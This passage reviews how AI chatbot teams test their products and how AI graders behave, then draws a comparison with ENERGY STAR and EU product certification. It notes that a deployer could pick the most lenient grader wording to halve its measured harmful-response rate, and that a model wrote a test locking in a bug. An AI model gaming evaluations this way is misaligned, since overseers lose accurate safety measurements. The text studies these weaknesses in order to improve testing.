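Teams spoke mostly about whether their products worked well. When Lu and colleagues asked the 27 companies about their core technical challenges, 16 named unstable or inconsistent output and 11 named factual errors, but only four (14.8%) named safety or compliance. The teams in Pan's interviews put quality and correctness ahead of security, and hoped the system's design would provide security, for example by letting an agent read data but not change it. Read-only access is a sensible precaution against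 deleted records, but it does less to stop an agent from revealing what it reads, and 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieved confidential data.

The categories overlap, so these numbers understate the attention to safety. A test for factual errors could catch both a wrong pharmacy closing time, which is a quality problem, and a wrong dose, which is a safety problem. For one medical transcription product, quality tests are largely safety tests too. One of van der Maden's interviewees, who worked on it, pointed out that a single wrong word can negate a whole clinical report.

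But a quality test catches a danger only if it includes the dangerous question. Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that tested only the "happy path", meaning ordinary requests from cooperative users. Such tests leave out customers in a crisis and people trying to extract somebody else's prescription. User feedback can catch a rude reply but miss a wrong dose, because a customer who believes the answer may well press thumbs-up.

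Microsoft is the only company in these studies with separate figures for different kinds of safety testing.

| Kind of check | Respondents who reported it |
|---|---|
| Security and vulnerabilities | 59.8% |
| Safety | 55.9% |
| Privacy | 55.8% |
| Red teaming (staff try to make the product misbehave) | 48% |
| Bias and fairness | 39.7% |
| Robustness | 33.5% |

These shares are lower than one might expect, given that Microsoft requires an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve every feature that uses a language model. A team needs approval again after a significant change, such as a switch to a new model. Perhaps specialists ran the tests for some respondents, or some worked on features that hadn't reached that stage. Product teams therefore can't approve their own releases, although the assessment still isn't independent of Microsoft. According to Nahar and colleagues, the board mainly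 confirms that teams followed the company's standard checks, so a hazard missing from those checks could still get through.

### The defence of informal testing

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that manual, intuitive testing is a necessary adaptation to how language models behave, and that researchers should help teams do it better instead of trying to replace it. Other researchers often describe such testing as a stage that teams will leave behind once they have better metrics.

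Product teams say that a general-purpose model can do well on a public benchmark and badly in a particular product. Many questions have no single correct answer, and the same question can get different answers on different days, so a team has to negotiate what counts as good. They also say that familiar scores often don't show what to fix, and that new testing tools can seem not worth the time they take to learn. A person can also notice something that nobody thought to measure. In one session, a user was delighted with a response that the developers saw as a bug.

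This is a persuasive account of how testing should begin. Nobody can write a rule against a failure they haven't imagined, and an hour of trying out the product may reveal several. One interviewee listed what they liked and disliked in the product's responses and turned the list into criteria for an AI grader, but still made the final decision themselves. A pharmacist who felt uneasy about an answer could turn it into a test case in the same way.

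Informal testing is much less persuasive as a way to decide that a product is safe to release. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations, a developer who tries 30 of them has a 74% chance of seeing none. Developers may also judge answers by fluency and tone, and an answer with the wrong dose can sound as good as one with the right dose. Van der Maden and colleagues don't measure whether products that relied on intuition later failed more or less often. Informal testing may persist because it finds things that metrics miss, but also because it is quick and cheap.

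The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Van der Maden and colleagues also want teams to move towards systematic evaluation. They recommend shared logs, regular meetings to update the criteria and experts who explain why a response failed. Their argument supports keeping human judgement in the process, but it allows that judgement to be recorded and to come from someone who didn't build the product.

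### How far to trust the answers

All these studies depend on what people say they do. An interviewee may describe the process the team intended to follow, or remember a careful launch and forget the hurried ones. The questions are also broad enough that a hospital can report that it evaluated a model whether it compared the model's predictions with the records of 50 patients or ran a year-long study.

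The way these studies found participants probably makes testing look more common than it is. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and acknowledge that they may have missed teams that had given up on formal evaluation. Pan and colleagues also recruited through their networks and at events for people who build agents, and they analysed only products that had reached at least a pilot. At Microsoft, fewer than 3% of the people who received the survey replied, although many of the others may not have worked on language models. About half of hospitals answered their survey in 2024. The analysts weighted the replies by features such as hospital size and ownership, but this can't correct for hospitals that didn't answer because they had little testing to report.

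Other biases work in the opposite direction. People who are frustrated with testing may be more eager to talk about it. Lu and colleagues used their survey to show the need for the benchmark they were introducing. Some of their answer categories, as they report them, also combine two claims. One pairs "low confidence" in an update with "lacking reliable evaluation mechanisms", which leaves no obvious answer for a company that tests thoroughly and still has doubts.

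The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, and comparisons between studies deserve even less, because different people answered different questions in each. The finding that teams rely on human judgement is better supported, since it appears in both interviews and surveys, and both at small firms and at Microsoft. Records would be stronger evidence than recollections, and Pan and colleagues say they are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems next.

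## Experiments on writing and grading tests

Experiments can measure things that surveys can't, because they don't depend on what teams say about themselves. Researchers can watch people choose their criteria, count the faults that a set of tests exposes and compare a grader's verdicts with human ones. Most of these experiments are small, and few involve a finished product.

### Criteria that change during grading

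In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people with experience building AI products use EvalGen, a tool that helps write tests. A model suggests criteria, which the user can edit. It then writes several possible checks for each criterion, as short programs or as instructions for an AI grader. Meanwhile, the user marks sample responses as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

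The participants graded responses that were supposed to pick out well-known names from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the responses, but they worked out many of their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad response, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any response that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns.

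Changing "all" to "most" made the test easier to pass. The researchers had supplied the task, so nobody had a launch date to meet or a reason to want a pass. Loosening a standard during testing is therefore not proof of gaming, though a team that wants a pass could loosen its standard in the same way and describe the change as learning.

Later studies found similar changes. In the field study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts helping to build a chatbot made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed its responses, and they disagreed with some of the AI grader's scores. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two rounds. Their standards shifted between rounds, so the researchers used ratings of the same control ideas to distinguish improvements in the ideas from changes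 in the raters' standards. Newer tools are designed to make use of such changes. *RubricCraft* (2026), for example, compares differing attempts at a task to find criteria that nobody had written down.

### Whose questions and whose criteria

The choice of criteria can also decide which of two products looks better. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", the informal testing that many product teams rely on. In its survey of 51 mostly technical AI users, 82% had done vibe-testing, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

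They then automated the practice for programming tasks. They described four imaginary users, from beginner to advanced developer, and had a model rewrite 100 standard problems to suit each one. AI graders compared two models' answers from each user's point of view, on qualities such as clarity and tone. If only one answer worked, it won automatically. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat its older GPT-4o.

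| Version of the problems | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
| Neutral rewording | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| Rewritten for the user | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

All four users have the same problems in the first row, so the difference between 9% and 88% comes almost entirely from the criteria. Rewriting the problems for the user reversed the result for the two less experienced users, while neutral rewording changed little. Rewriting had a much weaker effect for two models from the same Qwen family, moving the larger model's share by at most 16 points.

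The first row is better supported than the last. Six graduate students compared a small sample of answers and agreed with the AI graders 89% of the time on the original problems. They agreed less often on the rewritten problems, and that check was inconclusive, so part of the reversal in the last row may reflect the AI graders' own preferences.

Singapore's guidance lets a deployer set its pass mark relative to a competitor's product. If the effect carries over to chatbots, the pharmacy could score above or below the competitor depending on whether it used a pharmacist's questions and criteria or a worried parent's, and it could defend either choice.

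### Tests derived from the prompt

Writing test cases takes time, so several tools generate them. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works from the product's prompt. Its main example is a prompt that asks for a word's part of speech.

1. A model lists what a valid input looks like, here a sentence and one word from it.
2. It lists the rules that the output must follow, such as giving only the tag for the part of speech.
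3. It writes the opposite of each rule, such as giving the tag and the full name as well.
4. It writes test inputs for each rule and each opposite. One input asks about "play", which can be a noun or a verb and so might tempt a model to give two tags.
5. The tool runs the inputs, and an AI grader decides whether each output obeys the prompt.

The first version of the study compared these tests with ones that GPT-4o wrote when asked directly for varied and challenging test cases. The table shows the share of tests whose output the grader judged to break the prompt's rules, averaged over eight prompts. A higher share means the tests exposed more apparent faults.

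| Model running the prompt | Tests requested directly | PromptPex tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51% |

On Gemma, 21% of the tests based on the opposites of the rules exposed a fault, compared with 4% of those based on the rules themselves. However, about half of the improvement on GPT-4o-mini came from a single prompt for extracting names and topics, and the two methods did equally well on three of the eight prompts.

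GPT-4o also graded the outputs without seeing the inputs, so it could check whether an output had the right form but not whether the answer was correct. A grader with the same limitation would probably pass a brief, polite pharmacy response that gave the wrong dose.

Like other checks based on a prompt, these tests miss whatever the prompt's author forgot, although the method does reveal some gaps close to the existing rules. One prompt for sorting news articles into categories had no rule for an article that fitted two, and the model made up its own, which a developer could notice and correct. Users can also add rules to the list, but only for hazards they think of.

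### Measuring the quality of the tests

Software engineers commonly judge a set of tests by its code coverage and its mutation score. Code coverage, which is different from coverage of hazards, is the share of a program that runs during the tests. If the tests run eight lines out of ten, coverage is 80%, even if no test checks what those lines produce. For a mutation score, a tool plants small faults in the program, such as changing "more than" to "less than", and calculates the share that make at least one test fail.

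Engineers use coverage and mutation scores to estimate whether tests will catch real faults. Two older studies, mostly of tests written by people, cast doubt on these scores because larger test suites tend to score higher and catch more faults simply by being larger. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis for tests written by AI in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They studied ordinary Java software, not AI products. Eleven models wrote about 101,000 tests for 318 pieces of code that had each once contained a real bug.

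When the models worked from the corrected code, both measures were useful for comparing models. Branch coverage, which counts the alternative paths through the code that the tests follow, and the basic mutation score each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of real bugs caught (1 would be a perfect match). These figures come from only 13 data points, one for each model or mode of a model. Within a single model's tests, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. The measures may therefore help a company choose a model to write its tests, but they are much less useful for judging a particular suite from that model.

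When the models worked from the faulty code, coverage barely predicted which tests would expose the bug. One faulty function, meant to compare two pieces of text, wrongly reported that "abc" differed from the same letters stored in another format. A model read the code and wrote a test requiring that wrong answer. The test ran the code and passed, but it would have failed once somebody fixed the bug. Mutation scores didn't help either, because calculating them requires every test to pass at the start, which rules out any test that exposes the bug.

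A deployer makes a similar mistake if it copies its chatbot's current answers into the suite as the correct ones. If one of those answers contains a wrong dose, the suite will pass the wrong dose and fail the right one.

Neither measure transfers directly to a chatbot. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a prompt has no equivalent of lines that run or don't run. Planting faults is easier to imitate. For example, the pharmacy could delete the sentence about overdoses from its prompt and see whether any test fails. If none does, either the suite doesn't test that instruction or the model behaves well without it. The Java study doesn't show how well this would work for prompts.

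### How wording changes an AI grader's verdicts

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm. For one of the six models, DeepSeek V3, Claude graded between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same responses harmful, depending on the version. Simple rewording caused most of the variation. Claude graded 15.3% harmful when the instructions called it a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% when they called it a "seasoned content safety specialist". The two versions also differed in other wording, so the job title may not have caused the difference.

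Wording mattered most in debatable cases. Across the six models, it changed the share of responses judged harmful by up to 39.6 percentage points for requests involving copyright, but by no more than 5.4 points for any other type. For GPT-4.1, which produced few harmful responses, the overall share changed by only about two points. Wording therefore affects results more for a deployer with many borderline responses. Such a deployer could try several wordings, keep the most lenient, and cut its measured failure rate by more than half without changing the product.

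Zhang also tried other grader models. With the same four wordings, GLM-5 was slightly more lenient than Claude Sonnet. It graded 14.2% of responses harmful on average, compared with about 17% for Claude Sonnet in Zhang's main results. Claude Sonnet's reported average of 7.9% isn't comparable, because GLM-5 received the four wordings that produced the highest rates. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows that the versions give different results but not which is right.

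*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) used labels from professional annotators and gave 13 AI graders unusual definitions of safety. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information on a list of sensitive topics as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, these definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5%. The graders also did about as well with no definition as with an ordinary one.

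The graders could follow instructions in other cases, since most of them classified every example correctly when the definition made only ball sports unsafe. Problems arise when a deployer's policy conflicts with what the grader learned in training. The owner of a refund chatbot could tell the grader to fail any discussion of self-harm, and the grader might still pass replies that discuss it kindly and sensibly.

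*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the same problem in conversations about health. The researchers reversed the criterion and left the response unchanged, so every verdict should have reversed. Only 16.8% of verdicts reversed for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been unclear even though the researchers checked them.

### AI graders compared with people

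Several research teams have checked their own AI graders against human labels and published the counts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested how phrasing and language affect safety, *SARSteer* (2025) tested a safeguard for models that process speech, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested agents with and without a memory of earlier work.

| Study | Responses checked | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
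|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 13% | 13% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 2% | 14% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 855 | 5% | 5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 855 | 1% | 17% |

The first study reports a miss rate of 9.6%, which is the 26 missed cases divided by all 270 responses. The table gives 13% because it divides the missed cases by only the unsafe responses, of which there were about 195, judging by the study's other figures.

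Misses are more dangerous than false alarms because they lead to false passes, but false alarms also do harm. In *SARSteer*, all 43 false alarms came from responses that refused a request and then explained the danger or suggested something safer. A pharmacy chatbot should often respond this way, so a team that trusted such a grader might train its product to give curt refusals.

A grader's error rate can also change when the product changes. Adding memory to the agents raised the share of unsafe responses from 10% to 21% by human count. The AI grader measured an increase almost twice as large, from 13% to 34%. A correction based on the grader's error rates on the old version would have been wrong for the new one.

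Graders also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether responses respect human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar had the largest imbalance, with 14 to 20 missed violations for every false alarm.

Some evidence also favours AI graders. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI grader agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. That check covered only 90 responses, but the raters' disagreements show that human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Graders that search for set phrases are cheaper but can be far less accurate. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one such grader labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe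 ones, while the study's AI grader agreed closely with a human annotator.

### What helps

Letting people choose the criteria may improve the checks. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with an automatic tool on two tasks. They chose EvalGen's criteria themselves and gave it 16 human-graded responses per task. The automatic tool wrote its own criteria and received human grades for every response. For product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad responses with four checks, while the automatic tool caught 49% with nine. Both also rejected 39% of the good responses. For summaries of medical calls, EvalGen did no better, and both tools caught only a third of the bad responses. The human grades don't explain EvalGen's advantage on product descriptions, because the automatic tool had more of them. The advantage may have come from the human choice of criteria or from EvalGen's different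 way of selecting checks, but these effects can't be separated in this experiment.

Changing the grader's instructions has also measurably changed its results. Adding worked examples reduced Fanar's imbalance to about five misses per false alarm, although examples didn't improve every grader's agreement with people. Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, which more than doubled how often the graders followed an unusual definition. Explaining recent slang and events also made the graders more accurate on prompts that depended on that knowledge. A second AI grader is a poor substitute for human labels because two graders can share the same bias. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that agreement between two graders isn't enough to validate either one.

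Held-out cases, which the team doesn't look at while it adjusts the product or the grader, show whether an improvement extends beyond the examples that prompted it. *Evalet* (2025) used this approach, applying the grading criteria that participants had refined to a separate set of responses with known grading problems. None of these experiments measured how many false passes a held-out set prevents.

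None of them measured the effect of fixing the criteria in advance, either. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends that teams write down what they intend to measure and how they define it, but only as good practice. Criteria drift also suggests that a team will miss some criteria if it fixes them before seeing any responses. A reasonable compromise is to let the criteria change while the pharmacist grades a first batch, then fix them and the pass mark before anyone sees a second. If the second batch reveals a new kind of failure, the team should add a criterion for it and grade a third batch.

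## Checks on products sold on the maker's own declaration

Public authorities can check a maker's test results by buying a fridge or a hair dryer in a shop and testing it again, much as an AI team can check its own results on a held-out set. These checks show how often makers' declarations are wrong, which surveys of AI teams can't do.

ENERGY STAR, a US label for energy-efficient products, provides one of the most useful records because it moved from self-certification to third-party certification on 1 January 2011. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the label in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined in 1996. By 2009, more than 2,400 manufacturers used it on over 40,000 models, from furnaces to roof panels. The label is voluntary but valuable, because federal agencies generally have to buy efficient products that carry it or meet a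 similar standard, and a 2009 law provided nearly $300 million for rebates on labelled appliances.

Before 2011, the manufacturer of a typical product sent in a form with its own efficiency figures and certified that they met the label's requirements. As with Module A in EU law, nobody outside the company had to test the product first.

### Twenty fake products

For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented four manufacturers and 20 products. The companies consisted of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and nobody phoned them or visited their addresses.

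Fifteen of the products won certification. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It went through an automated system that flagged only unusual data, and EPA officials thought that probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor won approval within 30 minutes. The website for a room air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. An official questioned the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best similar product on the list, but accepted an email confirming the figure. Real businesses then tried to order a power adapter that didn't exist.

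Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification.

| What the programme required | Products | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The manufacturer's word | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Both rejections resulted from checks for outside testing. The investigators claimed that a designated testing body had approved their ventilating fan, but officials asked that body and learned that it had never tested the fan. Officials also rejected a light bulb that lacked results from an accredited laboratory. The air cleaner should have failed in the same way, because the investigators left blank the space on its form for a safety file number from Underwriters Laboratories, an outside tester. When officials asked whether the product met the safety standard, the investigators replied by email that it did. Officials approved it without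 contacting the laboratory, so the safety check became another form of self-declaration.

The investigation shows how easily a false claim could get through, but not how many real manufacturers made one. All the invented figures met the specification, so an official who compared the form with the requirements would have found nothing wrong. EPA and DOE officials said they relied on checks of products already in shops, but GAO didn't test those checks.

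One of those checks came from competitors. After rivals complained about how LG tested some of its refrigerators, DOE reached an agreement with the company on test methods and later ordered it to remove the label from some models. Rivals can check one another's claims this way because they all have to use the same published test. A competitor of the pharmacy chain could question its chatbot, but couldn't show that the chain's 95% figure was false without seeing the test cases and grading rules.

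Officials also hoped the threat of prosecution would deter false claims. But the warning on the application forms cited the wrong part of US law, and some forms had no warning.

### What shoppers were getting

Tests of real products were much more reassuring. For *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, bought two units of each of 60 labelled models, split equally among monitors, printers and DVD or audio equipment. A federal laboratory tested all 120 units and found that 118 (98%) met the specification, and most exceeded it. The two failures were units of the same printer model, which took too long to enter sleep mode. The watchdog found no evidence that self-certification was letting substandard products into the programme.

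One failure among 60 models is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, calculated the same way as the 4.9% for a perfect score on the pharmacy's suite. The sample also included only models stocked by major retailers, so it is weak evidence about obscure brands. Still, these three groups of manufacturers seem to have declared their products accurately, though investigators obtained a label for a petrol-powered clock only months later.

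Other checks from the period had more mixed results. EPA's *Maintaining the Value of ENERGY STAR* (2007) reports the agency's own tests and a separate programme for light bulbs. DOE (2012) describes a pilot programme for home appliances that the department launched in 2010.

| Check | Models tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's tests of ten product categories, up to 2007 | 172 | 3 (2%) |
| Compact fluorescent light bulbs, 2006–07 | 62 | 13 (21%) removed from the list |
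| EPA Office of Inspector General, 2008–09 | 60 | 1 (2%) |
| DOE's pilot for home appliances, from 2010 | 239 | 24 (10%) referred to EPA |

The failure rate in DOE's pilot depended on how failure was defined. The department first tested one unit of each model and followed up only if that unit performed more than 5% worse than its specification. Forty-four models (18%) did. The department could then test up to seven more units and use statistics to decide whether the whole model fell short or the first unit was unusually poor. Twelve of the 44 were acceptable, DOE referred 24 to EPA, and eight dropped out of the testing, some because shops no longer sold them. The failure rate was 18% after one unit and 10% after the second stage. Without the 5% allowance, the failure rate could have been higher.

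Results also varied widely between products. Of the 77 room air conditioners in the pilot, 13 were referred to EPA, but none of the 19 water heaters were. Two refrigerators performed more than 150% worse than the specification. A single failure rate for self-declaration would mean little, because the rate depends heavily on the product and how hard it is to make well.

### An accurate label that says little

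The Inspector General's staff also bought 30 units without the label. Eighteen of them (60%) met the specification, including eight of the ten monitors. Two of the unlabelled DVD or audio products used less standby power than 38 of the 40 labelled ones.

EPA typically sets a specification so that roughly the most efficient quarter of products qualify, but technology had improved since it set these specifications. The DVD requirement dated from January 2003, six years before the tests. The manufacturers' declarations were nearly all true, but shoppers could learn little from them about which product was more efficient. EPA disagreed with the watchdog's conclusions but accepted its recommendation to test unlabelled products too.

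The pharmacy's pass mark could have the same problem. If the chain truthfully reports that its chatbot scored 95%, but a chatbot with no safety instructions would have scored 93%, the report is accurate but provides almost no information about the chain's safety work. A deployer can check this with little effort by running its tests on the model without safety instructions, just as the watchdog tested products without the label.

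Manufacturers can also gain by cheating on shared tests. GAO cites findings by *Consumer Reports* and DOE's inspector general that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate energy test results. The declared figure would then be a poor guide to the electricity bill, even though it accurately recorded the test result.

### After outside certification

GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) describes the new system, in which an EPA-recognised laboratory has to test each new product and an EPA-recognised certification body has to confirm that it qualifies. EPA and DOE had agreed on outside laboratory testing in September 2009, before the public learned of the fake products.

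Checks after sale expanded as well. EPA tested no labelled products between 1992 and 2001, and only 244 models between 2002 and 2009. That averages about 30 models a year out of more than 40,000, or fewer than 1 in 1,000. Certification bodies must now test a share of their certified models every year. ENERGY STAR's current minimum is 10% for most categories and 5% for some, such as computers and televisions. EPA can choose up to half of the models, and the certification body picks the rest at random.

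EPA disqualified 53 models in 2011 (EPA, *2011 Achievements in Brief*) and 87 in 2012 (EPA, *Twenty Years of Saving Money and Protecting Our Climate*). Testing was still expanding in 2011, so the increase doesn't mean that products got worse. *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%*, an article in a trade magazine (Contracting Business, 2013), gives an overall compliance rate of 93% for 2012. The 97% in the headline is for heating and cooling equipment, and comes from that industry's own association, which runs a certification programme.

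The rate was almost the same 11 years later, in the thirteenth year of third-party certification. In 2023, certifiers tested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94%, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products*. So third-party certification doesn't prevent every failure.

Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 disqualifications in 2023 but only 132 of the tests, a failure rate of about 34%, compared with about 3% for all other products. These rates are rough because some of the models EPA disqualified in 2023 had failed their tests in an earlier year. But light bulbs had also done badly in 2006 and 2007, and ENERGY STAR now supervises brands more closely if their bulbs come from factories with many disqualifications. When a product has persistent manufacturing problems, a certificate based on early samples may be weak evidence about the units sold later.

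### Why this isn't a clean comparison

The 98% from 2009 covers only three kinds of electronics, while the 94% from 2023 includes light bulbs, fryers and windows, so the lower figure doesn't show that outside certification made things worse. The table below matches similar products as closely as the published counts allow, using the Inspector General's tests and DOE's pilot from around 2010 and EPA's counts for 2023.

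| Product | Failures around 2010 | Failures in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors, printers, DVD and audio equipment | 1 of 60 (2%) | 3 of 161 (2%) |
| Room air conditioners | 13 of 77 (17%) | 0 of 20 |
| Refrigerators and freezers | 8 of 94 (9%) | 5 of 120 (4%) |
| Clothes washers | 2 of 39 (5%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| Dishwashers | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0 of 13 |
| Water heaters | 0 of 19 | 0 of 17 |

Few electronics failed in either period, so certification could not have reduced their failures much. The failure rate for home appliances fell from 10% to about 3%, but much of that drop came from air conditioners. Without them, the rate fell from about 7% to 4%, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. The 4% for refrigerators and freezers also depends on all five failures being household models, and some may have been commercial.

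Even the matched figures can't isolate the effect of certification, because EPA also tightened many specifications and the testing methods changed. EPA estimated that 87% of standard dishwashers would meet the 2008 requirement, but only 21% would meet the one it introduced for 2012, so products may have improved even if the compliance rate stayed the same. Around 2010, the agencies chose which models to test, while in 2023 the certifiers chose at least half of them at random. Manufacturers were also paying the certifiers to check products the certifiers had approved.

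Certification and more frequent checks after sale also began at the same time. The 1,218 tests in 2023 were about 40 times EPA's yearly average before the switch. A manufacturer that exaggerated its figures in 2005 was very unlikely to be tested, but would now have a real chance of being tested each year. The checks alone might have produced much of the improvement. No group of manufacturers kept self-certifying after the checks became more frequent, so the record doesn't show how much each change contributed.

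Some manufacturers may also have left. All of them had to sign a new agreement by November 2010 to stay in the programme, and officials told GAO that they hadn't tracked how many failed to sign. If companies with weak products were more likely to leave, average compliance would have risen even if no company had improved its products.

### Electrical goods bought in European shops

A badly insulated hair dryer can kill someone, which is a much more serious failure than a monitor wasting a little electricity. In 2022, TIC Council, the trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, tested 120 CE-marked products that its members had bought from ordinary shops in seven EU countries (Intertek, 2023). The products included hair dryers, irons, toasters, fans, space heaters and battery chargers. None showed any sign of third-party certification, so all were apparently sold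 on the manufacturer's own declaration.

Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) reports that 85 of the 120 products (71%) didn't meet the standards. Only 28 (23%) had dangerous faults that could put someone in hospital, cause permanent injury, start a fire or destroy property, while the other 57 had less serious faults. The tests covered only the safety clauses of the harmonised standards, such as those on heating and double insulation, but these included clauses on warnings, so a missing warning could count towards the 71%. The 23% is therefore the better measure of danger, and is still alarmingly high for products that people hold next to wet hair.

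The association's members sell certification, so they benefit from a result that makes self-declaration look unsafe. Intertek and Nemko are both in this business. A laboratory with no ties to TIC Council did the testing, using the same standards as manufacturers, which partly addressed this conflict of interest. But the members chose the products, although Nemko describes the choice as random.

TIC Council also concluded that safety had worsened since its first study in 2012. BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* reports that the share of products with dangerous faults rose from 17% to 23%. With a sample of 120 products, the 23% could be off by seven or eight percentage points in either direction through chance alone, so the rise is weak evidence that safety worsened.

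The UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, has no such commercial interest. Its *Product safety baseline compliance research* covers 700 products that it tested between October 2021 and March 2022. Only 360 (51%) met all the relevant requirements. The share was 55% for products from shops and 48% for products bought online, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the other 49% had faults in their labels or markings that probably wouldn't affect safety, while others failed a test in a way that could cause harm. The UK figure is lower than TIC Council's 71%, but the two studies covered different products and requirements, so this doesn't show that British products were safer. In both studies, nearly half or more of the products failed at least one requirement, although their makers or importers were legally responsible for meeting them all.

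A "compliant" result can also be weak evidence that a product is safe. The UK's *OMP product testing programme* bought products from online marketplaces and recorded each as compliant or non-compliant. In its first two quarters, inspectors examined 1,557 products by eye, without laboratory tests. A charger with correct labels could have counted as compliant even if it would later catch fire.

### The missing comparison group

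None of this shows that third-party certification would have prevented the faults, because every product in TIC Council's study was self-declared. If the same tests found dangerous faults in 20% of certified hair dryers, certification would be almost useless, but if they found them in 2%, the case for it would be strong.

EESS's *2019-2020 Check Testing Report* (2023) describes tests that regulators in Australia and New Zealand ran on products they had bought. The tests focused on Level 3 equipment, the highest-risk class, which needs a certificate before sale. They included no group of self-declared products for comparison. The results can't simply fill the gap in the European study, because the two regions sell different products and the tests cover different clauses.

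The failure rate also depends on how inspectors choose products. EESS's *Check Testing Report 2022-23* (2026) explains that the regulators use accident reports, recalls and earlier test results to decide which types of equipment to test. This is a good way to find dangerous products, but it tends to give a higher failure rate than a random sample would. A regulator that gets better at finding bad products could report worse compliance every year while the market improves.

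Comparing toy recalls in the US and the EU is a poor way to judge whether outside testing makes products safer. US law generally requires an outside laboratory to test children's toys, while the EU lets toymakers declare their own products safe if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the risks. But recall numbers depend on how thoroughly authorities check toys and what they count as dangerous. Many factories also make the same toy for both markets. If a US test leads such a factory to remove a toxic paint, European children benefit too, which narrows the difference in safety between the two markets.

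A better-controlled study would buy certified and self-declared versions of the same product, from the same shops at similar prices, and send them to a laboratory that didn't know which was which. Matching prices matters because companies that pay for a certificate may also pay for better parts. The same design would work for chatbots. A researcher could ask the same questions of chatbots that had passed an outside assessment and similar ones that had passed only their makers' tests, then have pharmacists mark the answers without knowing which chatbot gave them.

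### What self-declaration saves

Outside certification costs money, and much of the cost falls on companies whose products were already fine. When GAO interviewed 23 ENERGY STAR manufacturers in 2011, almost all said taking part had become more expensive, and many saw the new testing as unnecessary. Some small companies said they might certify only their most efficient models. A maker of specialised products argued that certifying each one would cost so much that companies like it would have to leave. A few manufacturers expected big firms to dominate and prices to rise.

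The interviews took place within months of the change, and 23 companies can't represent more than 2,000. Almost all of the companies interviewed planned to stay, and 18 were satisfied or very satisfied with having joined. Many of the retailers, states and electricity companies that GAO interviewed thought outside testing made the label more credible. Even so, the concern about small and unusual products applies strongly to AI. A deployer with one modest chatbot would spread the cost of an assessment over few customers, and might need another assessment whenever it changed the prompt.

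Certification can also slow trade. A European manufacturer can declare its own kettle safe at home, but if another country requires a separate assessment, the manufacturer has to pay for it and wait for the result. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires approved outside laboratories to test many electrical products. The European Commission proposed that OSHA accept manufacturers' declarations instead, but in 2010 OSHA declined to change the rule.

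Accepting declarations would have changed OSHA's job, because self-declaration depends on market surveillance. OSHA's inspectors visit workplaces to check on employers. They don't monitor the products manufacturers sell, and an agency without a system for doing so can't safely drop the outside test. Manufacturers would have saved money, but the government would have had to pay for surveillance or leave workers at risk.

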